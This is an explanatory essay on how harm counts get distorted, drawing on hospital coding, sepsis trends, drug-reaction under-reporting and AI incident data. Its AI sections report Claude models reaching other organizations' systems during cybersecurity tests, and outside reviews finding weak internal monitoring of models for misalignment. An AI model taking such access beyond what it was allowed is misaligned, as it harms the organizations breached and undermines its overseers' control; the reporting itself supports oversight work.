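A change in the mix of users can create a trend that doesn't exist in any group. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of adults and 0.3% of teenagers every week. If teenagers go from 10% to 20% of users, the overall figure rises by a sixth, from 0.12% to 0.14%, although neither group's rate has changed.

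A company can change its product at the same time as it changes its measurements. In the post that reported its figures, OpenAI also announced that it had updated the model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. If the share of flagged messages later fell, users might be doing better, or they might be leaving the conversation sooner. The company could find out more by giving a new feature to a random half of users first and applying the same classifier to both halves in the same week. Even then, it would need other evidence to learn how the users who left were doing.

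Incident databases have a similar problem. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AI Incident Database's totals for a company or system can change when editors merge two entries for it or change its name, even if no new incident has occurred. For example, if one spelling of a company's name has 40 incidents and another has 5, merging them could raise the company's total from 40 to 45. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they retrieved the data.

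The database's October 2026 guide also expanded its vocabulary for AI agents, but it doesn't require editors to relabel every old record. The number of incidents labeled as involving agents could therefore rise partly because editors use the label more. Keeping the same label can also be misleading, since a product with the same name in 2022 and 2026 may work very differently.

### Rescoring the same conversations

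Suppose a company reports that 0.5% of conversations showed signs of suicidal thinking last year and 0.9% this year, an increase of 80%, but it replaced its classifier between the two years. To measure the effect of the change, it runs both classifiers on the same 10,000 conversations from last year. The old one flags 50 and the new one flags 80, which gives a comparability ratio of 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. Dividing this year's 0.9% by 1.6 gives about 0.56% on the old scale.

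| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's conversations | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| This year's conversations | about 0.56% (estimated) | 0.9% |

The increase is about an eighth on either scale. Most of the published rise came from the new classifier.

Ten thousand conversations are too few to be sure of this. Suppose both classifiers flagged the same 45 conversations, the old one alone flagged another 5, and the new one alone flagged another 35. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would then run from about 1.3 to 1.9, which puts this year's figure between 0.46% and 0.68% on the old scale. The true rate could even have fallen. With a million conversations and the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 0.55% and 0.57%. Rescoring a million conversations is affordable because no person has to read them. If it cost as much per conversation as Anthropic's Clio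 did in 2024, the total would be about $500.

Dividing by the ratio also assumes that the extra flags rise and fall with the real cases. But the new classifier's 30 extra flags might all be false alarms in harmless conversations. They would then stay at about 30 per 10,000 however many real cases there were, and subtracting 0.3 percentage points, which gives 0.6%, would be better. The company could avoid the choice by also running the old classifier on this year's conversations, but none of these methods shows which classifier is more accurate.

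### When the old conversations are gone

Rescoring works only if the company still has the text. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, to protect users' privacy or comply with the law, it can use a new classifier introduced in June to rescore conversations from May but not from the previous year. It would have to run both classifiers on live traffic for a few weeks before the switch and publish the ratio of their results. If it changes classifiers every few months, it would have to multiply several ratios to compare one year with the next, and each ratio would add uncertainty. Google's more private design, in which staff see only anonymized totals, would also require this overlap, because nobody can apply a new definition to an old total.

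A company also needs a working copy of the old classifier. If that classifier ran on an AI model that has since been shut down, the company can still apply the new classifier to any old conversations it has, but it can't express new figures on the old scale.

Rescoring old conversations can also mislead if users have deleted some of them. Someone who wrote about suicide may be more likely to delete the conversation than someone who asked for a recipe. The remaining conversations would then contain a smaller share of serious cases than the original traffic did, so rescoring them could make last year's rate look too low and the increase since then too large. The company could check for this by running the old classifier on the remaining conversations. If it now flags 0.4% instead of the original 0.5%, the deletions have lowered the measured rate.

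Storing everyone's conversations for years would solve some of these problems, but I doubt better statistics would justify the loss of privacy. A company could instead ask some users for permission to keep their conversations, and run every new classifier on that same collection. It would need to add new conversations regularly, because people will find new ways to talk about distress and new models will reply differently.

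## How do payment and penalties change what gets recorded?

Hospitals and insurers record a diagnosis more often when it raises their payment, and may record it less often, or under another name, when it brings a penalty. Doctors who have learned to look for a condition also find more of it, whether or not anyone pays them to. In American health data, payment and attention together have large effects on what gets recorded, while researchers still disagree about the effect of penalties. AI companies have obvious reasons to prefer low counts of harm, but nobody has shown that this preference has made a company's published count too low.

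### Recording more because it pays

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for most stays, depending on the patient's diagnosis group. Other diagnoses on the claim can move the patient into a better-paid group. *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* explains that since 2008 Medicare has treated the two most severe stages of bedsores as major complications, which often raise the payment significantly. Suppose a hospital gets $12,000 for treating a broken hip, or $18,000 if the patient also has a major complication (both amounts are invented). If the doctor's note mentions only "a sore on the heel", the coder has a good reason to ask how deep it is. If nobody asks, the data won't show a severe sore even if the patient has one.

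The incentive is more direct in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover people who would otherwise be in traditional Medicare. The government pays the insurer a regular amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded diagnoses. If the payment for an average member is $12,000 a year and a newly recorded diagnosis adds 0.2 to a member's score, the insurer receives about $2,400 more, even if her care costs the same as before. A doctor in traditional Medicare earns money mainly from services, so she has less reason to list every condition.

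MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, compares the scores of Medicare Advantage members with those of similar people in traditional Medicare. In 2024 extra coding made the members' scores about 14% higher, and MedPAC projects a difference of about 10% for 2026. Medicare cuts all the members' scores by 5.9% to allow for this, which still leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion.

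The difference varies a lot between insurers. In 2024, eight organizations had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare, but 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than Medicare's standard cut. An analyst comparing illness rates between two insurers could therefore mistake a difference in coding for a difference in health.

The projected fall from 14% to 10% comes largely from a new formula for risk scores, which Medicare phased in between 2024 and 2026 to make payments depend less on differences in coding. Insurers may be recording nearly as many diagnoses as before and receiving less money for them.

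Insurers dispute MedPAC's figures. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, cites a much lower estimate of extra coding, 1.5% to 2%. The estimate comes from leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the program. The lobby group has an interest in a low number, but the officials' estimate deserves more weight than the group's own opinion would. The size of the disagreement depends on whether the officials' estimate should be compared with MedPAC's 10%, before the standard cut, or its 4%, after the cut.

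MedPAC names both fraud and more thorough record-keeping as causes of the extra diagnoses, and considers it often impossible to separate them with the available data. Even its higher estimate therefore doesn't mean that these diagnoses are false. Some of the difference exists because doctors in traditional Medicare leave out real conditions, so the better-paid records might be more accurate for a surveillance analyst.

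### Recording less because it is punished

In 2008 Medicare tried the opposite incentive and, under a 2005 law, stopped paying extra for certain complications that patients develop in the hospital, including severe bedsores and some infections. Medicare had to know when each problem started, so from January 2008 hospitals had to mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. A severe bedsore still raised the payment if the patient arrived with it from a nursing home, but not if it developed on the ward.

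A hospital can respond by turning patients more often, which prevents sores. It can also examine everyone's skin on arrival and record sores that staff previously wouldn't have noticed for days. Or it can describe a sore vaguely, or mark it as present on admission when it wasn't. All of these reduce the count of hospital-acquired sores.

Suppose 100 patients have severe bedsores. Forty arrived with them, but staff notice only 10 of those cases in time, so the hospital appears to have caused 90. If staff start checking everyone's skin on arrival, the count drops by a third, to 60, even though the hospital hasn't prevented any sores.

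Researchers who wanted to know whether care had improved therefore looked for data that hospitals don't use for billing. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) used infection data that hospital staff had reported to the CDC. It compared two kinds of infection covered by the nonpayment policy, bloodstream and urinary infections from catheters, with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy didn't cover. In 398 hospitals and health systems, rates of all three were already falling before the policy, and none of the trends changed significantly afterwards.

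In *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015) found a larger effect in 1,381 hospitals that sent data to a nursing quality database. They estimated that the policy improved the trend by 11% for the bloodstream infections and 10% for the urinary infections, with no significant effect on bedsores or injuries from falls. Neither study relied on billing codes, so coding can't fully explain why their results differ. Hospitals also count these infections themselves, and staff who know that a count matters may judge borderline cases differently.

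In *Effect of Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired, Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection*, Meddings, Reichert and colleagues (2012) studied claims from Michigan and found that the nonpayment rule lowered the payment for only 25 of 781,343 hospital stays in 2009. Hospitals often coded urinary infections but rarely recorded that a catheter had caused one. Some may have left out the catheter to avoid the penalty. But the German hospitals that Kuklik and colleagues studied also left the cause out of many codes, so ordinary omission could explain most of the missing catheter records.

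The dispute isn't settled by the common research design of comparing operations that a penalty covers with operations it doesn't. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes* used this design to study the 2008 policy, which covered operations such as hip replacements but not others such as gallbladder removals. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, used it to study a later program that penalizes the worst-performing quarter of hospitals, and found no significant effect on infections after colon surgery or abdominal hysterectomy. The comparison removes trends that affect all surgery, but it can't separate better care from different coding, because hospitals have a reason to change their coding for just the covered operations.

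### Recording better because someone is looking

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. US claims data suggested that it was becoming much more common and that a smaller share of patients were dying of it. Over the same years, campaigns taught doctors to recognize sepsis sooner, and hospitals had financial reasons to use codes that indicated sicker patients. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that greater awareness and financial incentives together led to more thorough diagnosis and coding.

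*Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) tested the trend by counting sepsis in two ways in the same 409 hospitals. One count used billing codes. The other applied a fixed rule to the clinical records, looking for blood cultures, antibiotics and signs of failing organs, so it didn't depend on anyone writing "sepsis".

| Average change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical records |
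|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Share of sepsis patients who died in the hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |

A rise of 10.3% a year compounds to 63% over five years. The clinical records suggest that most or all of that rise came from changes in recording.

Better recording can also make treatment look more successful. Suppose a hospital codes only its 100 sickest sepsis patients, 30 of whom die. The next year it has a similar mix of patients and the same outcomes, but it also codes 50 milder cases, 5 of which end in death. The death rate among coded patients falls from 30% to 23%, although care has not improved.

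The comparison can't show how much of the rise came from payment and how much from awareness, because both increased together. Awareness can also raise counts based on clinical records, because if doctors order more blood tests, a fixed rule will detect more organ failure.

Codes do not always rise faster than the illness. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 when measured from clinical records, but fell by 2.9% and 4.0% a year under two methods of counting it from codes. An analyst who adjusted the coded trend downward because of the American study would have made the error worse.

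Coded disease rates can rise steeply because codes initially miss many cases. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019 when reviewers read the records, compared with 1.0% to 1.4% from codes. If coders gradually began to record every case that reviewers find, the coded rate would triple or quadruple even if the number of sepsis cases stayed the same.

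### The argument about AI companies, step by step

The suspicion that AI companies undercount harm rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company that builds a model also defines the harm, runs the classifier and chooses what to publish.
2. A high count can hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or bad press.
3. The company can lower a count through choices that look reasonable, without inventing anything.
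4. Published counts are therefore probably lower than independent counts would be.

The claim about control is mostly true, as OpenAI's October 2025 figures illustrate. The main exceptions are studies of donated conversations, which cover far fewer people.

There is some evidence that high counts harm the companies that publish them. OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning led to a headline about a million users, which the company would have avoided by publishing nothing. But a hospital can look up how a severe bedsore affects its payment, whereas an AI company can only guess how much harm it would suffer if its published rate were a tenth of a percentage point higher. The pressure to keep counts low may be strong, but nobody has measured it.

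Whoever produces a count has a lot of discretion, because the case definition and the grouping rule can each change the result substantially. OpenAI defensibly left milder signs out of its figure for psychosis and mania, but including them would also have been defensible.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a company that could distort its figures may not do so. To test it, outsiders would need to run a study like the sepsis one, applying the company's published definition to the same conversations and comparing their total with the company's. Nobody has published such a comparison for any AI company, so there is no direct evidence that incentives have distorted a count of harm to users.

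The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of measurement. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models and keeps a fuller version private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' accounts, in the August 2026 report, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

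The public statement left out the most important uncertainty, though it wasn't false. It is one sentence about research speed, so it can't show that Anthropic or any other company leaves out such uncertainty when discussing harm to users.

A low count can also have an innocent cause. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, mentions that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Anyone reading the flags from those months as a measure of misuse could have been misled.

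### Why a company might want to find more

Companies also gain from finding abuse. A scammer who uses a chatbot damages the product's reputation, but banning him lets the company tell customers and regulators that its safeguards work. A high count of detected abuse can therefore be good publicity. Companies probably have an incentive to keep a count low when it suggests that their model hurt someone, and high when it shows them catching criminals. This is a guess based on companies' interests, and no study described here has tested it.

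Companies sometimes publish things that make them look bad. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company then found a fourth:

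- The original search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access.
- In August, staff noticed the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in it.
- Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

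Preparing for an outsider therefore raised the count by a third, from three to four, as an awareness campaign can raise the count of sepsis. The fourth incident dated from January, but a chart by date of discovery would show a new problem in August, when only the searching had changed. Anthropic chose to search more than 3,000 times as many transcripts and published the result, which is evidence against the idea that it simply hides bad news.

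A company can appear worse because it detects more cases. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,000 of whom show suicidal intent. The first company's classifier finds 800 of them and the second company's finds 400. Ignoring false flags, the first company publishes a rate of 0.08% and the second 0.04%, so a newspaper that ranks them by this rate will recommend the second. If a regulator fines companies for high counts, the cheapest way to avoid a fine is to use a worse classifier.

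### An outsider reads the private report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows what can happen when outsiders see evidence that the public doesn't. The three METR researchers read the internal version of the August report. The section they reviewed covers the risk that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Anthropic's assessment of that risk depends partly on monitoring what its own models do inside the company.

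The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

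Three informed reviewers judged that selective publication made this safeguard look better than it was. Their judgment doesn't show that Anthropic chose the examples to create that impression, since a company may have security grounds for withholding details of weak monitoring. The reviewers also described their work as relatively lightweight. They read what Anthropic had written about its monitoring and did not inspect the logs. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

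METR had much more access for its next assessment, which ran from August to the end of October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), readers could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

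METR's findings cover more than one company. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a trial exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI.

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with internal tools, though the company can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

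*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These are serious objections to relying on METR as a regulator, but they cast less doubt on its findings so far, which have often been unwelcome to the companies.

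In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She wants outsiders to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the evaluator as well as the company. A percentage of users is at least more precise than "low risk", so an audit of a harm count could avoid some of this vagueness if the company published its definition of harm.

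### How Medicare checks the codes

CMS audits the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers report for their members. It selects a sample of an insurer's members and asks for the medical records behind the diagnoses that raised their risk scores. Trained coders read the records, and if they find no support for a diagnosis, the insurer may have to repay money.

*CMS Rolls Out Aggressive Strategy to Enhance and Accelerate Medicare Advantage Audits* (2025) reports that completed audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayments of 5% to 8%. CMS planned to audit all of roughly 550 eligible contracts every year instead of about 60, and to expand its team from 40 coders to about 2,000. Prosecutors can also act, and HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts* mentions a recent $556 million settlement involving Kaiser Permanente.

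The audits have two weaknesses that matter for AI. They are slow, and an audit of AI logs that took ten years would describe a model nobody uses anymore. They also start from diagnoses the insurer submitted, so they can find codes that shouldn't be there but not illnesses the insurer failed to record. That makes sense when insurers earn more by recording more. With AI harm, people mostly worry about missed cases, so an auditor would have to look for harm that was not recorded.

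| | Medicare Advantage audit | Equivalent for AI logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the sample | Medicare | The auditor |
| What the sample contains | Diagnoses that raised a payment | Flagged and unflagged conversations |
| What errors it can find | Diagnoses without support | False flags and missed cases |
| Who reads the records | Trained coders | Clinicians, under strict confidentiality rules |
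| What happens after a mismatch | The insurer may repay money | The company corrects its figure and may pay a fine |

The auditor would also need the classifier version that produced the published figure, and proof that the company hadn't removed any conversations before the sample was drawn. Companies that delete conversations quickly, or that let no one read them, would have to arrange the check in advance.

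At five minutes each, the 7,000 readings in the validation study outlined earlier would take about 580 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for six people. Long conversations would take longer.

The fine should depend on the gap between the published figure and the auditor's estimate, not on how high the published figure is. Suppose one company reports 0.15% and the auditor estimates 0.16%, while another reports 0.05% and the auditor estimates 0.15%. The second company should pay, even though its published figure was lower. A company would then gain nothing by using a classifier that misses most cases.

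So far, outside evaluators in the United States work mainly by agreement with the companies. Anthropic says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a stronger measure that Congress is considering, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to others. Liability would give companies another reason not to find harm, so the evaluators would need the right to search the logs themselves. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

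## How much harm do incident reports miss?

In health care, voluntary reports miss most of the harm that more thorough searches find, but the share they miss varies widely, from about a quarter in one study to 96% in another. Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor therefore won't give the true total. There is no comparable estimate for AI. To produce one, researchers would have to search thoroughly for harm among a group of users, then check how much of it anyone had reported.

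### How a report goes missing

A drug regulator will hear about the woman with gastritis only if somebody suspects the aspirin and takes the trouble to report it. Many cases go unreported because the people involved never suspect the drug.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey of 132 health professionals. Eighty-two said they had always reported the suspected reactions they knew about, but that includes 43 who had never reported any because they had never recognized one.

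Recognizing reactions isn't enough either. Of the 77 people who had reported at least one, only 39 said they always reported them. A 2009 review found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about reporting, according to its 2023 update by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*.

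### Where the 94% figure comes from

Papers on drug safety often state that 94% of drug reactions go unreported. The figure comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies had looked intensively for drug reactions, and the review calculated what share of the reactions they found had never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

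Under-reporting rates of 82% and 98% imply a ninefold difference in the true number of reactions. Suppose a regulator receives 600 reports about a drug. If 82% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 3,300. At 94% it is 10,000, and at 98% it is 30,000.

Doctors don't consistently report serious reactions more often than other reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for the more serious ones. In nineteen other studies, each of a particular drug and a serious reaction to it, the median was 85%.

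The 94% is therefore the midpoint of very different studies, all at least 20 years old. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* misquotes it as a maximum, saying under-reporting is "as high as 94%", but it also gives good examples of how much reporting varies. In Canada, doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. At one Australian center, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. To estimate the actual number of cases, a regulator would have to multiply its reports by 25 in the first case and by 1.4 in the second.

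### Three searches of the same patients

*‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of finding harm in the same 795 patients, who had all stayed in one of three large American hospitals in October 2004. The researchers counted as harm any unintended injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, or that killed the patient.

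The first method was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of rules from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that search billing codes for signs of harm. In the third, the Global Trigger Tool, nurses and pharmacists look through a patient's chart for clues, such as an antidote, an abnormal lab result or an order to stop a drug. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient came to harm, and a doctor has to approve their conclusion.

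At one hospital, a team led by doctors also reviewed all of the patients' records, which gave the researchers a reference standard. The researchers also tested the Utah/Missouri classification, a longer list of billing codes, at that hospital.

| Method | Harmful events found at all three hospitals | Sensitivity at one hospital | Specificity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
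| Utah/Missouri billing codes | Not tested | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% | 100% |

The "ten times" in the title compares the trigger tool with the Patient Safety Indicators. The tool found almost 90 times as many events as voluntary reports did. These hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain why staff reported so few events. The longer code list found eight times the share of harmed patients that the Patient Safety Indicators found, but with more false alarms. This fits the earlier evidence that accuracy depends on the rule as well as the data.

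The three counts add up to exactly 393, the total number of events, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. The second seems more likely, since the trigger tool's reviewers also looked at billing codes. If so, the Patient Safety Indicators and the voluntary reports may have found more events than their counts show. The sensitivity figures from the single hospital are better evidence, and they are just as unfavorable to voluntary reports.

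The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool, helped pay for the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. But the gap is far too large for a modest bias to explain. Classen and colleagues think even their total is too low, because charts leave out some harm that an observer on the ward would see.

### Why hospital staff don't report

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used the trigger tool in a study of Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each harmful event. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimates that these systems captured only 14% of the events.

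Hospital administrators said that 62% of all events went unreported because staff had not seen them as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Administrators may prefer to blame a misunderstanding rather than fear or overwork, so these shares are uncertain. Still, the shares suggest that the biggest problem was recognizing harm, as in Finland.

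The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) again attributes the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and investigators couldn't tell what had happened with the other 16%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

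The increase from 14% to at least 35% is not a direct comparison, because the second study also counted events that hospitals had found without incident reports. Hospitals found most of the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. They may be searching harder while their staff report no more than before. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of this work, describes the results as similar to those of a decade earlier, but acknowledges that hospitals may have improved.

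A legal duty to report doesn't solve the problem. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and they reported five of those 15. Vague definitions of harm can't explain every gap either, because few people would doubt that a fall is harmful if it causes a major injury and puts a nursing home resident in the hospital. In a 2025 study that the overview also lists, nursing homes failed to report 43% of such falls.

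### How publicity raises the count

If a newspaper reveals that a drug may damage the liver, doctors who read the story will suspect the drug more often, and reports will rise even if injuries don't. Drug safety researchers call this stimulated reporting. Crisafulli and colleagues warn that once a concern is widely known, it is very hard to draw conclusions from the number of reports.

Suppose a drug injures the livers of 1,000 people a year and doctors report 2% of the injuries. The regulator receives 20 reports. If doctors report 6% after a news story about the drug, the regulator receives 60, even though the number of injuries hasn't changed.

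The proportional reporting ratio, a common statistical method in drug safety, doesn't remove this effect. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the same share for all other drugs. Suppose that before the story, 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports (2%) were about the liver, compared with 1% of reports on other drugs. The ratio was 2. After the story, 60 of 1,040 reports (5.8%) are about the liver, and the ratio is 5.8. An analyst who didn't know about the story might conclude that the drug had become more dangerous.

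Injury dates can help separate the two explanations. If most of the 40 extra reports describe injuries from before the story appeared, the increase must come largely from reporting, because the story can't have caused those injuries.

Counts of AI incidents are probably subject to the same effect, though none of the studies here measures it. A widely read story about a chatbot and a suicide could lead other families to come forward and reporters to look for similar cases. Databases also encourage people to submit reports. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard of the people who submit the most, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as a way to improve its coverage. It may well do so, but a burst of competition among contributors would also produce more reports, which could be mistaken for an increase in AI harm.

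### Estimating what nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists of events can sometimes show how many events are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one source finds 60 harmful events and another finds 40, with 12 in common. The first source found 12 of the second source's 40 events, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all events, there must be 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general:

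total = (events in first source × events in second source) ÷ events in both

The estimated total here is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200 events. The two sources together contain 88 different events, so about 112 are missing from both. The overlap of only 12 events makes the estimate imprecise, and a common method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 140 to 295.

The calculation also depends on matching events correctly. If analysts failed to match 4 of the 12 shared events because the two sources described them differently, the estimate would rise to 300. Such mistakes would be easy to make with the AI incident databases, which group reports by different rules.

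The most important assumption is that the sources are independent, meaning that an event in one source is no more likely than other events to appear in the second. Two databases that both get their events from the news violate this assumption. Suppose there are again 200 events, but the press covers only 80. One database includes 60 of the 80 and the other includes 40. Even if the two selections are unrelated, about 60 × 40 ÷ 80 = 30 events will appear in both. The formula then gives 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80, which is the number of events the press covered and leaves out the other 120.

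This would be a serious problem for anyone combining the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor, because both draw heavily on the press. Hospital records and a company's usage logs would be a better pair, because a person can reach a hospital without appearing in the news. But even these would not be fully independent if, for example, a chatbot persuaded some users in crisis to seek care.

### What AI companies must report

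AI incident laws differ most in how much harm has to happen before a company must report an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California |
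| What it covers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; some deception by a model | Same as California |
| Near misses | No | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
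| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |

The European definition is much broader. It includes harm to which an AI system contributed indirectly, and a single person's death or serious illness is enough. California's law is mainly about disasters, but its clause on deception applies even if nobody was harmed, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The theft of a model doesn't qualify under the California law if nobody has been injured with it.

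The four incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems probably wouldn't have qualified either, because they apparently injured nobody and resulted from a configuration mistake rather than deception. An earlier version of New York's law would have set an even higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

As of December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents since August 2025. The deadlines in the table apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems.

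The public will learn little from individual reports because California keeps them confidential. Starting in January 2027, the state must publish an anonymized summary every year. A low number in the first summary will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents happened, that few met the definition, or that companies failed to notice or report them.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has separate fields for when an incident began, when it ended and when someone detected it. Analysts could use these dates to check whether a rise in reports comes from new incidents or from the discovery of old ones. But the form doesn't define "end", which could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering.

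### When people notice before the monitors do

AI companies have an advantage over hospitals because software can monitor their systems all the time, but this monitoring still misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The study covered incidents in the running of cloud services, which may hurt nobody, so its figure doesn't estimate how much harm to users goes undetected. It also couldn't include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed, so monitors probably caught less than 61.7% of all incidents. People may sometimes have reported a problem that a monitor would have caught a minute later. Still, the figure shows that a company relying only on automatic alerts would risk missing many of the problems it now knows about.

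Harm to users is probably harder to detect automatically than a failing service. A monitor can measure how quickly a server responds, but it can't detect that someone has stopped sleeping or spent their savings. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies depend entirely on reports from affected people to learn about some kinds of harm, especially harm spread thinly across many people.

### The case for an AI reporting system

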